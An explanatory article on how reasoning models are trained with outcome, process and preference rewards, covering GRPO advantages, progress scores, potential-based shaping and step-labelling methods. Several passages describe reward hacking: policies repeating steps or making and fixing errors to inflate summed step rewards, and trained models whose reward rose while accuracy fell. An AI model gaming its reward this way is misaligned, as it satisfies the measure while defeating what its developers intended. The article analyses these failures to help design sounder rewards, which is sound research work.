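# Process rewards and switching between reward sources in the training of reasoning models

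## Reasoning models and the rewards that train them

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out useful intermediate work before it gives an answer. OpenAI released an early example, o1-preview, in September 2024. Another is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Reasoning models tend to do better than ordinary language models on mathematics, programming and other tasks that take several steps.

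Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model produces text, something assigns the text a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more probable. The model has no worked solution to copy, so what it learns depends heavily on what the reward measures. The reward can be based on the final answer alone, on each step of the reasoning, or on how well people like the response, and some developers change it during training.

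In this setting, researchers call the model the policy, meaning a rule that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

A written solution also divides into larger units, called steps. Suppose a teacher buys five boxes of twelve pencils and hands out 17, and we want to know how many remain. A solution might have three steps, each on its own line: "5 × 12 = 60", "60 − 17 = 43" and "The answer is 43". Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, divided solutions at the line breaks, with the final answer in the last step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) first trained its model to write one step per line, so that software could find the boundaries easily. Free-flowing reasoning has no such obvious boundaries. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language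 Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, list the definition of a step among the field's open difficulties, and describe methods that merge neighbouring steps or cut the text according to the model's confidence. Because what counts as a step is a convention, two research groups that score "each step" may be scoring different things.

### One round of training

A policy samples its output from probabilities, so it can produce different solutions to the same problem on different attempts. Training uses this variation by having the policy solve one problem several times, scoring the attempts, and making the better ones more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout.

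The most common algorithm for this purpose is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The rollouts for one problem form a group: 64 of them in that work, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. GRPO then asks of each rollout how its reward compares with the rest of its group. The result is the group advantage:

group advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

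Suppose the policy attempts the pencil problem four times and gets it right once. A program gives 1 for the correct answer and 0 for any other.

| Solution | Final answer | Reward | Reward − mean | Group advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 12 = 60; 60 − 17 = 43 | 43 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 5 × 12 = 60; 60 − 17 = 53 | 53 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 5 + 12 = 17; 17 − 17 = 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
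| 5 × 12 = 50; 50 − 17 = 33 | 33 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 1/4, or 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times, which average 0.1875. The standard deviation is the square root of that average, about 0.433. Dividing 0.75 by 0.433 gives an advantage of 1.73, and dividing −0.25 by 0.433 gives −0.58. Advantages computed this way always add up to zero, apart from rounding.

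The update raises the probability of every token in the first solution and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other three, by an amount that depends on the advantage. Two mechanisms limit this change. GRPO compares each token's new probability with its old one, and once the ratio has moved outside a set range in the direction of the update, GRPO stops pushing that token's probability further. A separate penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself. The procedure then repeats on the next batch of problems, with the updated policy generating the new rollouts.

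Subtracting the mean compares each reward with the group's average on the same problem, so a correct solution gets a larger advantage when the policy rarely solves the problem than when it usually does. Older algorithms needed a second trained model to estimate the expected reward. Dividing by the standard deviation is more contentious. It gives rare successes more weight. If two of the four solutions had been correct, each correct one would have received an advantage of 1, while a single correct solution among eight would have received 2.65. Some papers leave the division out, including *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Without it, the single correct pencil solution has an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25.

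The second solution in the table begins with the same correct line as the successful one, "5 × 12 = 60", but GRPO gives that line −0.58 because it gives the whole solution −0.58. With a single reward for the final answer, every token of a solution receives the same advantage, and *VeriGate* (2026) identifies this as the reason that GRPO cannot assign credit to particular steps. (The formula in *DeepSeekMath* also averages over a solution's length, so a token in a long solution weighs less than a token in a short one, but all tokens within one solution still have equal weight.) Over many rollouts some of this evens out, because a good first line will appear in successful solutions more often than a bad one does, and training will raise its probability more than lower it. In any single group, though, GRPO cannot distinguish the correct line from the faulty one.

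Nor can the policy learn anything from a group whose rewards are all the same. If all four solutions fail, the mean is 0 and so is every difference from it. If all four succeed, the mean is 1 and the differences are again 0. The advantages vanish and, the drift penalty aside, the policy stays as it was. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how often this happens. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability

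p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a policy solves a problem one time in twenty, a group of four rollouts will have identical rewards about 81 percent of the time. Using sixteen rollouts lowers the figure to 44 percent but takes four times as much compute. Bay and Yearick also show that for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the whole update depends on the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.433 for one success in four, 0.5 for an even split, and zero when all the rewards are the same. The training method in *DAPO* (2025) discards groups with identical rewards and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. This prevents the discarded groups from diluting the update, but the policy still learns nothing from problems it always fails.

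### Outcome, process and preference rewards

The 1s and 0s in the pencil example are outcome rewards, meaning that each is a single reward for a whole solution, based on its final answer or result. When a program computes an outcome reward, researchers call it a verifiable reward. For mathematics, the program can compare the final answer with a known one, as in the table. For code, it can run the submission against unit tests, which are small checks that a given input produces the right output.

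A process reward, or step reward, is given for an individual step. In the second pencil solution, which received an outcome reward of 0, a process reward based on correctness might be 1 for "5 × 12 = 60" and 0 for "60 − 17 = 53". Such scores usually come from a process reward model (PRM), a trained model that reads the problem and the solution so far and scores the latest step. The score can measure either the step's correctness or its progress, which is how much the step changed the chance of reaching a correct answer.

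Preference rewards are based on people's comparisons of responses. For example, a pupil might ask for help with the pencil problem and receive two replies. Both reach 43, but one explains why the multiplication comes first and the other only gives two equations. A person picks the one with the explanation. Thousands of such choices make up the training data for a preference reward model, which learns to predict which response people would prefer and gives each response a single score.

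Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual mathematics, which goes back to the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If the two replies have scores a and b, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores matters. Scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73 percent chance that a person prefers the first reply, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Unlike an outcome reward of 1, a preference score of 2 rates a response only relative to other responses and does not indicate whether anything in it is true.

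Terminology varies between papers. Liu and colleagues use "outcome reward model" for any model that scores a complete response, whether the score represents correctness or human preference. Using "outcome" only for the result of the task distinguishes correctness from human preference, which matters because training can push the two in different directions.

### How finely a reward judges, and where it comes from

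A reward has a source, such as a trained model or a program, and a granularity, which is how much of the output it judges at once. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, treats these as separate dimensions of design, and every combination is possible. Discussions of these rewards often conflate the two, since "process reward" suggests a trained model, where most process rewards come from, and "outcome reward" suggests a program.

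People can judge the individual steps of a solution. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark only the first major mistake, then counted every step before it as correct and every step from there on as incorrect.

Programs can also check single steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of a mathematical proof in ordinary language with a counterpart in Lean, a formal language, and labels the step according to whether Lean's checker accepts the counterpart. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a simpler check. Each basic operation in a solution comes with a declaration of what it takes in and what it should return, and a program tests whether the operation matches that declaration.

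| Source of the reward | Whole response | Single step |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Match with a known answer; unit tests for code | Lean's verdict on a proof step (*LeanPRM*); check on an operation's input and output (*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*) |
| Trained model | Preference reward model | Process reward model |
| Person | Choice of the better of two responses | Positive, negative or neutral label (*Let's Verify Step by Step*) |

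Every trained model in the middle row learned from labels that came from another source. The human judgements in the bottom row mostly reach the policy through such a model, because a single update can involve hundreds of rollouts, too many for anyone to read. Developers therefore collect human labels once and train a model to reproduce them. They can train a PRM on Lean's verdicts in the same way. A reward described as "human preference" may not be based on human judgements at all. The preference pairs behind the helpfulness reward in *DeepSeek-R1* came from the judgements of another language model, DeepSeek-V3. Evaluating a reward therefore requires knowing both what produces the score during training and whose judgement it imitates.

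Developers can use rewards from more than one cell. They can mix rewards by adding several together with fixed weights throughout training, or switch by changing the reward that drives training, or its weight, along the way. A switch can change the reward's source, its granularity or both. Switching from unit tests to a preference reward model changes only the source, while switching from a PRM to an answer match changes both, so any effect on the policy could be due to either change.

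### Reward hacking

Every entry in the table stands in for something developers want but cannot measure directly, such as sound reasoning or real helpfulness. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) cite the example of a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items, which earned points, instead of finishing the race as the designers intended.

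A version of this could happen with the pencil problem. A fifth solution might read "5 × 12 = 50; 50 − 17 = 43". Both lines are wrong, but the errors cancel, so an answer match gives the solution a 1. GRPO would then make both errors more likely. One such accident is not reward hacking, but a policy that drifted toward such solutions because they earned reward would be a case of it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute the general problem to compression. A score reduces many qualities to one number, so good and bad behaviour can receive the same score, and training will favour whichever is easier to produce. They apply this explanation to rewards from human feedback, AI judges and programs.

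Skalse and colleagues give a stricter definition, under which a pair of reward functions is hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. They give the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values all three rooms equally. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, its reward and the owner's are a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom still omits the kitchen, but no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise its score while leaving the owner worse off.

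Such omissions can stop being safe once the robot may also choose at random among its options, with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions are then unhackable only if one of them is constant, meaning it gives every policy the same score, or if both rank all policies identically. A language model is a policy that chooses at random in this way. The theorem establishes that a harmful change of policy exists, but how likely a given training run is to produce it depends on the reward, the policy and the length of training.

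## What a score for a single step can measure

Suppose a policy has to add up the odd numbers from 1 to 99 and writes these five lines:

1. "We need 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 99."
2. "Pair the numbers from the two ends: 1 + 99, 3 + 97 and so on each make 100."
3. "There are 50 pairs, so the total is 5,000."
4. "But 50 numbers make only 25 pairs, so the total is 25 × 100 = 2,500."
5. "The answer is 2,500."

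Suppose a model writes a five-line solution in which line 1 restates the problem, line 2 has the key idea, line 3 contains a slip, line 4 corrects it, and line 5 gives the correct answer. Researchers have used process rewards to measure a step's correctness, its value or its progress, and these measures can give the same line very different scores.

### Correctness, value and progress

A step is correct if it contains no error and follows from the problem and the lines before it. Line 3 scores 0 because 50 numbers do not make 50 pairs. The other four lines score 1.

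The value of a step is the chance that a given model, continuing from the end of that step, reaches a correct answer. Researchers usually estimate it by having the model finish the solution many times and calculating the fraction of correct answers. If 80 of 100 continuations from line 2 reach the correct answer, 2,500, the estimated value is 0.8.

Progress is the change in value that the step brings about. Writing V(t) for the value after t steps and V(0) for the value before the first one,

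progress of step t = V(t) − V(t − 1)

With some invented values, the solution scores as follows.

| Step | Correctness | Value after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0.5 | |
| 1. Restatement | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2. Key idea | 1 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| 3. Slip | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 4. Slip caught | 1 | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| 5. Correct answer | 1 | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| Total over the steps | 4 | 3.4 | +0.5 |

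In reinforcement learning notation, V(s) is the value of the partial solution s before a step, and Q(s, a) is the value after taking step a from s. The difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the step's advantage, which is the same quantity as progress. The group advantage in GRPO differs because it compares whole solutions with one another.

Correctness depends only on the text, but value and progress also depend on which model continues from it. A much stronger model might succeed 99 times in 100 from any of these lines, so even the slip would have a progress of about zero. The value before a step is the average of the values after each step the measuring model might write next, weighted by their probabilities. Progress therefore averages zero over that model's own next steps, and a positive score means that a step leaves the model more likely to succeed than its average next step would.

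Value combines the quality of a step with the quality of everything before it. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, use beam search to illustrate the problem. Beam search keeps a few promising partial solutions and extends each by another step. In their example, one candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but starts from a promising partial solution, while another raises the chance by 0.20 from a poorer one. A search that ranks candidates by value keeps the harmful step and discards the helpful one.

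*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Li et al., 2026) makes a similar argument about agents, which are models that act over many turns with tools such as a web browser. A high score in an easy situation and a moderate score in a hard one may reflect equally good actions, and subtracting the value of the situation removes the difference in difficulty. Agents complicate the definition because a tool's reply is partly random. The value after an action therefore has to be averaged over the possible replies, or else the action would get credit for a lucky search result.

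### Adding the scores over a solution

Reinforcement learning usually tries to maximise the total reward over a solution, although some methods use the lowest step score instead. Maximising a total can reward a policy for repeating itself. If the policy repeats its restatement ten more times, the value stays at 0.5 after each copy, and the summed value rises from 3.4 to 8.4. Summed correctness rises from 4 to 14, because every copy is a valid step. Repetition late in the solution raises the summed value even faster, since each further "So the total is 2,500" after line 4 would add about 0.9.

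Summed progress remains at 0.5 however many copies there are. The intermediate values cancel in pairs:

(V(1) − V(0)) + (V(2) − V(1)) + … + (V(T) − V(T − 1)) = V(T) − V(0)

Here T is the number of steps. Once the solution has a final answer, V(T) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so V(T) is the outcome reward. V(0) depends only on the problem and the measuring model. Every correct solution to this problem therefore has a total progress of 0.5, and every incorrect one has −0.5, whatever its steps.

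The cancellation works only if losses count as well as gains. Suppose a developer set negative progress to zero to reward improvement without punishing exploration. The solution above would then earn 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.1. A solution that went straight from the key idea to the correct total would earn only 0.5, so the policy could increase its reward by making errors and then fixing them. Something similar happened in an early experiment with a simulated bicycle. The agent received a bonus for progress towards its goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly.

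### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem. Their method, potential-based shaping, begins with a potential Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each situation. The extra reward for a step is the difference

Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

(If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the first term is also multiplied by the discount factor.) Adding such differences to the original reward does not change the optimal policy, whatever Φ is. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other change except rescaling the original reward can make a worse policy optimal in some task.

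Progress fits this scheme exactly. If Φ is the value of a solution while it is unfinished and zero once it is finished, adding the differences in Φ to the outcome reward gives line 2 a reward of 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and line 5 a reward of 1 + 0 − 0.9 = 0.1, as in the table. Progress therefore spreads the outcome reward, minus a constant, over the steps.

Exact progress measured with one fixed model therefore leaves the goal of training unchanged, and can affect only how quickly or reliably the policy gets there. GRPO makes the point vividly. Suppose a developer adds the total progress, multiplied by some weight α, to the outcome reward R. The new reward for each solution is

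R + α(R − V(0)) = (1 + α)R − αV(0)

Subtracting the group's mean removes V(0), which is the same for every solution to the problem, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1 + α. The group advantages are therefore unchanged, so any benefit from progress has to come from giving different steps of a solution different credit.

Shaping can still greatly affect how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that, for several algorithms that learn Q-values, shaping has the same effect on every update as starting from Q-values based on the potential. A good potential can therefore speed up learning. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) warn that a bad one can slow learning and waste exploration, though the optimal policy stays the same.

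The potential can measure something other than the chance of success, such as agreement with a reference solution. In *ExpRL* (2026), a judge model scores each partial solution on this agreement, and a segment earns a positive reward only if adding it raises the score.

Because any potential works, errors in the estimated values don't change the goal either, as long as the developer computes progress as the difference between successive estimates from one function and uses the true outcome at the end. The errors then cancel when the step rewards are added up over a solution. If a PRM predicts each step's progress directly, its errors may not cancel, so they can change the goal.

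### When the best policy survives

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study this case, in a paper mainly about how much data outcome-only training needs. Their Theorem 6 starts from any policy μ, good or bad, and supposes that a learned reward approximates μ's advantage. It has three premises:

- The squared error of the learned reward is small on average over some distribution of partial solutions and next steps.
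- The distribution has good coverage, so that no policy reaches any combination of partial solution and step far more often than the distribution does.
- The trained policy comes close to maximising the total learned reward.

The trained policy then comes close to the best attainable true reward. It falls short by at most the shortfall left by the training algorithm plus a term that grows with the number of steps, gaps in coverage and the error of the learned reward.

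The proof uses the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Write J(π) for the average true reward of a policy π. The lemma states that

J(π) − J(μ) = the average total of μ's advantages over the solutions that π writes

For written reasoning, this is the same cancellation as before, averaged over many solutions. Each solution's total progress is its outcome minus V(0). The average outcome is J(π), and V(0) is J(μ), the success rate of μ from the start, so the average total progress is J(π) − J(μ). Because J(μ) does not depend on π, a policy that maximises the total advantage also maximises the true reward. Using the learned advantage instead of the exact one introduces an error for the best policy and another for the trained policy, and the bound adds both to the algorithm's own shortfall.

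The coverage premise is hard for language models to meet. A partial solution contains all the text so far, so almost every one is unique, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that step-level coverage then becomes the much harder condition of covering whole solutions. The theorem holds cleanly with exact advantages, but its guarantee may be very weak with a learned PRM and a policy that has drifted into unfamiliar text.

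Theorem 7 shows that Q-functions do not have the same property. For some task and policy μ, maximising the total of μ's Q-values gives a true reward at least 1/3 below the best policy's reward of 1. The proof uses a two-step task, which can be thought of as choosing a method and then choosing whether to finish carefully or carelessly, with the rewards as chances of a correct answer. Algebra always works with a careful finish and never works with a careless one. Trial and error works two times in three with a careful finish and half the time with a careless one. The policy μ chooses algebra and always finishes carelessly.

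The Q-value of choosing algebra is 0, because μ would not reach a correct answer from it. The Q-value of choosing trial and error is 1/2, because a careless finish would still work half the time. The advantage of each step is its Q-value minus the value before the step.

| Method | Finish | True reward | Total of Q-values | Total of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | Careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
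| Algebra | Careless | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Trial and error | Careful | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Trial and error | Careless | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A policy that maximises the sum of Q-values uses trial and error carefully. Its Q-values sum to 7/6, but it loses 1/3 of the true reward. The sums of advantages equal the true rewards because μ itself receives no reward.

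Jia and colleagues conclude that using a Q-function in place of the reward is "theoretically incorrect". This is fair as a claim about guarantees, but one constructed task is not enough to tell how much a typical training run would lose. The harm comes from adding up the Q-values. Using only the value at the end of a finished solution would give the ordinary outcome reward.

Advantages can also mislead if each step is judged alone. In the table, choosing trial and error has an advantage of 1/2 and choosing algebra has an advantage of 0. Algebra has the higher total only because a careful finish later earns a large advantage. Theorem 6 covers a policy that maximises the total over the whole solution, but an algorithm that credited each step only with its own progress could still choose the wrong method.

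Potential differences and advantages are sufficient to preserve the best policy, but other step rewards may also preserve it on a particular task. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) gives the exact condition. Every policy that is optimal for the process reward is also optimal for the outcome if and only if, at each point in the task, every next step that could lead to the highest total process reward could also lead to the best outcome.

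The condition can fail when the ranking reverses, as with the Q-values above, where trial and error has the higher total but algebra has the better outcome. It can also fail when two options tie. Suppose a solution may have at most ten lines and every valid line earns 1. On the tenth line, the correct answer and another restatement of the problem both earn 1. Answering earlier would give up the points for the remaining lines. A policy that restates the problem ten times and never answers is therefore optimal for the process reward.

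Wu and colleagues tested the effect of such rewards in a small task with an exactly computable best policy. An agent had to identify a hidden target and could first consult tools that gave noisy evidence, with a penalty for doing so. Models trained on outcome and process rewards learned different decision rules. When the best actions according to the process rewards more closely matched those according to the outcome, the models' decisions shifted in the same direction.

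### Which model measures the progress

Exact progress has a fixed total whichever model measures it, but how that total divides among the steps depends heavily on the model. Setlur and colleagues made this choice the centre of their method. In 2024, PRMs trained on automatic labels had improved on outcome rewards by only 1 to 2 percent when used in reinforcement learning, and they suspected that the labels measured the wrong thing. They proposed to give each step the combined reward

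Q^π(s, a) + α × A^μ(s, a)

Here π is the policy being trained, and Q^π is the policy's chance of success after the step. A^μ is the step's progress as measured with a separate model μ, called the prover, and α is a weight.

Using the policy itself as the prover adds nothing. If μ is π, the combined reward equals (1 + α)Q^π − αV^π. The subtracted term is the same for every step the policy might take from a given point, so the update has the same direction as one based on the outcome alone. A weak policy would also be a poor prover of its own steps, because it fails from nearly every point and so almost no step would show progress.

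A very strong prover fails for the opposite reason. It can recover from almost any step, so its chance of success hardly changes. When Setlur and colleagues trained policies on the values of strong provers, without subtracting the value before the step, the policies learned only to rephrase the question. Every restatement had a high value because a strong prover could still solve the problem after it.

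They looked for something in between by giving the policy several attempts. A best-of-K prover samples K continuations and succeeds if any of them is correct. If the policy has a chance p of success from some point, the prover's chance is

1 − (1 − p)^K

This magnifies useful steps when the policy is struggling. A step that raises p from 0.01 to 0.05 makes progress of 0.04 when measured with the policy itself, but about 0.146 with a K = 4 prover, whose chance rises from 0.039 to 0.185. When the policy is capable, a large K hides even serious errors. The slip in the example lowers p from 0.8 to 0.2, but with K = 32 the prover's chance falls only from almost 1 to 0.999. In beam search with a 2-billion-parameter model, K = 4 worked better than K = 2 or K = 32.

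In the paper's theory, which assumes an idealised update with exact scores for every possible step, the guaranteed improvement grows with how much the prover's advantages vary among the steps the policy might write. It falls if the prover and the policy disagree too much about which steps are good. A prover can meet both requirements while being weaker than the policy, so strength is the wrong criterion for choosing one. In the search experiments, a 9-billion-parameter prover helped a 27-billion-parameter policy more than a prover of the policy's own size did.

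The combined reward has its influence because it gives up the protection of Theorem 6. The derivation holds the distribution of partial solutions fixed during each update, so a step gets credit for its own progress but not for the progress it makes possible later. If each step also received credit for all later progress, the prover's contribution from that point on would add up to the outcome minus V^μ(s). Because V^μ(s) is the same for every possible next step, the prover would not, on average, change the direction of the update.

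Suppose that in the two-step task the policy already behaves perfectly, choosing algebra and finishing carefully, while the prover is the careless μ. The combined reward is 1 + 0 for choosing algebra and 2/3 + α/2 for trial and error. If the weight α is above 2/3, trial and error gets the higher reward, and the update pushes the policy away from the best method. The theory of Setlur and colleagues requires the prover to avoid this kind of disagreement, but a developer who does not know the best policy cannot easily check for it.

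Their training results were nevertheless strong for the time. They trained Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH, a collection of competition problems, using PRMs that predicted the prover's progress. The combined reward raised accuracy by 11 percent for the smaller model and 15 percent for the larger one. This was over 7 percent more than training on outcomes alone, and about six times as sample-efficient. For both models, the better prover was the smaller model before reinforcement learning.

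The policies also kept more variety in their solutions. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the smaller model trained on the combined reward was over 7 percent more likely to solve a problem at least once than the one trained on outcomes alone. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-only model did worse than the model before reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration. Unlike an outcome reward alone, the combined reward can reinforce steps that made progress in a solution that failed.

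A more recent comparison gives some support to using progress as a training label. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, labelled the same 80,000 solutions in different ways and trained a PRM on each set of labels. The PRM trained on labels that followed the combined reward scored 49.6 on PRMBench, a test of judgements about single steps, compared with 38.8 for the PRM trained on labels based on value alone. When the PRMs chose among sampled solutions to MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy was 47.2 percent with the combined labels and 45.4 percent with the value labels.

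The best PRMBench results in the comparison came from labels that Lee and colleagues based on how much a step raised a model's log-probability of the correct answer, minus the average rise for several wrong answers. These labels alone produced a score of 58.8. The experiment tested how well PRMs judge solutions but did not use them to train a policy.

### Useless steps, repaired errors and lucky guesses

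The restatement in line 1 is valid but useless, so it gets full marks for correctness and none for progress, which seems right for this model. Another model might do better after restating the problem in its own words, and the restatement would then have positive progress. Setlur and colleagues argue that a step reward should not discourage steps merely because they are trivial, repetitive or even incorrect, since a policy may need such steps to reach an answer.

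The scores for the repaired error depend heavily on the scoring rule. Judged line by line, the slip in line 3 is incorrect and the repair in line 4 is correct. The first-mistake rule of Uesato and colleagues would give 0 to both the repair and the correct answer after it, because they follow the slip. Scoring by progress gives the slip −0.6 and the repair +0.7, the highest score of any step. Together they contribute +0.1, the same as the policy would have received for going from 0.8 to 0.9 without an error.

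However, progress does not reliably reveal errors. If the measuring model learned to catch this slip every time, the value after line 3 would hardly drop, so the progress score would barely penalize the slip, even though 50 numbers still would not make 50 pairs. That is reasonable for someone who only wants the right answer, but a reader who needs to rely on each line would want the correctness score.

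Progress performs worst on lucky guesses. Suppose that after the restatement the policy writes "The answer is 2,500", with no working. The value jumps from 0.5 to 1, so the guess earns +0.5, the same total as a full solution. Progress can also reward a mistake, as in the pencil solution whose two errors cancel, "5 × 12 = 50; 50 − 17 = 43". If the value fell from 0.9 to 0.1 after the first mistake and then rose to 1, the second mistake would earn +0.9. Progress is no more reliable than the outcome check it comes from, and an answer match cannot distinguish a derivation from a guess. Penalising the guess requires judging the reasoning itself or using a stricter outcome test, such as requiring a complete proof.

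### Conditional reward modelling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, connect steps to the outcome in another way, which they call conditional reward modelling. Instead of estimating how likely success is, their PRM estimates when a solution becomes hopeless. They define a wrong state as one from which the solution can no longer reach the correct answer. For each step t, the PRM predicts h(t), the probability that the solution enters a wrong state at that step, given that it has not already done so. The probability of having avoided a wrong state through step t is then a product:

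S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)), which is the change in log S(t). The rewards for a whole solution therefore add up to log S(T), the log of the predicted probability that the final answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping, with log S as the potential.

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the reward is never positive. A harmless restatement earns 0 at best, so a policy gains nothing by repeating it. But no step can make up for an earlier penalty. If the PRM gave the slip in line 3 an h of 0.6, the reward would be log 0.4, or about −0.92, and S would drop to 0.4 and stay there or fall further, even after the repair. Unlike value, which rose with the good idea in line 2, S can never rise. S is therefore better thought of as a record of the damage so far than as the chance of success from here.

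The definition of a wrong state is also awkward for models that correct themselves. The policy reached 2,500 after its slip, so by definition the slip was not a wrong state. When a solution's final answer is correct, training raises the PRM's S(T) by lowering h for every step, including slips and lucky guesses. When the answer is wrong, training lowers S(T) and also teaches the PRM to place the failure at the step marked as the first error in the training data.

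Those error labels raised accuracy when Zhang and colleagues used the PRM to choose the best of 128 solutions to each MATH500 problem. Accuracy was 38.2 percent without the labels, 47.6 percent with a tenth of them and 56.6 percent with all of them.

The guarantee from shaping applies only when the differences are added to a true reward. When a developer trains without checking answers, as the method allows, the total reward is the PRM's prediction of success, so the training objective is only as accurate as that prediction.

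Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found conditional rewards robust in a test without answer checks. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, on the rewards of several PRMs. With an ordinary PRM, and with one trained to rank steps by their Q-values, the reward rose while accuracy fell and the solutions became repetitive, much as one would expect when step scores are summed. With conditional rewards, accuracy reached 77.8 percent on MATH500, compared with 71.6 percent for the ordinary PRM and 76.0 percent for PURE, which uses the lowest step score.

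On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model trained on conditional rewards scored 43.3 percent and PURE scored 26.6 percent, a difference of five problems on a test with only 30. Adding answer checks to the conditional rewards raised MATH500 accuracy to 80.4 percent but lowered the AIME score to 33.3 percent. PURE with answer checks scored higher on MATH500, at 82.4 percent.

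## How step scores are produced

People can mark steps by hand, or a program can continue a partial solution many times and count the successes. Other methods compute a score from the probabilities that language models assign to the text, or use a language model as a judge. These methods differ greatly in how much human labor and computation they need, and they do not all estimate the same quantity.

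### Human labels

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI had annotators read solutions to MATH problems one step at a time. They marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was hard to classify, for example because it was valid but misleading. The resulting dataset is called PRM800K.

Annotators worked in two phases. In the first, which produced about 5 percent of the data, they saw several candidates for the next step, labelled each and chose one to continue from. In the second, they read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. OpenAI mostly chose wrong solutions that its latest PRM had rated highly, and periodically retrained the PRM on the new labels. Screening and quality-control questions helped catch careless work.

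Stopping at the first error saves labour, and *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) cites the OpenAI work as evidence that labels up to that point are enough for a PRM. However, any steps after the error go unlabelled. In the solution that added up the odd numbers, an annotator would mark the mistake in line 3 as negative and never label the correction in line 4.

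These labels mainly estimate correctness, although the word "reasonable" lets annotators judge usefulness to some extent. Annotators make mistakes, but a harder problem is that they label solutions from only one model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Math-Shepherd*, compared a PRM trained on PRM800K with one trained on their own automatic labels. The PRM trained on automatic labels was better at choosing among LLaMA models' solutions to MATH problems. They attribute this partly to having four times as much data and partly to PRM800K's solutions having come from GPT-4, which writes differently from the LLaMA models. Developers cannot easily pay for new human labels whenever the policy changes.

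### Sampled completions

*Math-Shepherd* labels steps automatically by estimating the value of each partial solution. A language model, called the completer, finishes the partial solution N times. The soft label for its latest step is the fraction of completions that reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. If two of three completions succeed, the soft label is 2/3 and the hard label is 1.

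Wang and colleagues sampled eight completions per step to label about 440,000 solutions, then trained a PRM on the hard labels. The trained PRM predicts a label directly from the text, so sampling is needed only to build the training data.

A hard label can differ a lot from the value. The slip in the odd-number solution left a value of 0.2. The chance that at least one of eight completions succeeds from there is 1 − 0.8^8, or 83 percent, so the slip would usually be labeled a good step. The opposite error occurs on difficult problems. If the completer succeeds only 5 percent of the time after a correct step, all eight completions fail 66 percent of the time, and the step then gets a 0.

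More completions make hard labels less likely to mark a correct step wrong, but more likely to mark a wrong step correct. Wang and colleagues marked 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand and compared the automatic labels with their own. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were 86 percent accurate at four completions and less accurate with more. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human marks as completions were added. PRMs trained on the two kinds of label nevertheless performed about equally well.

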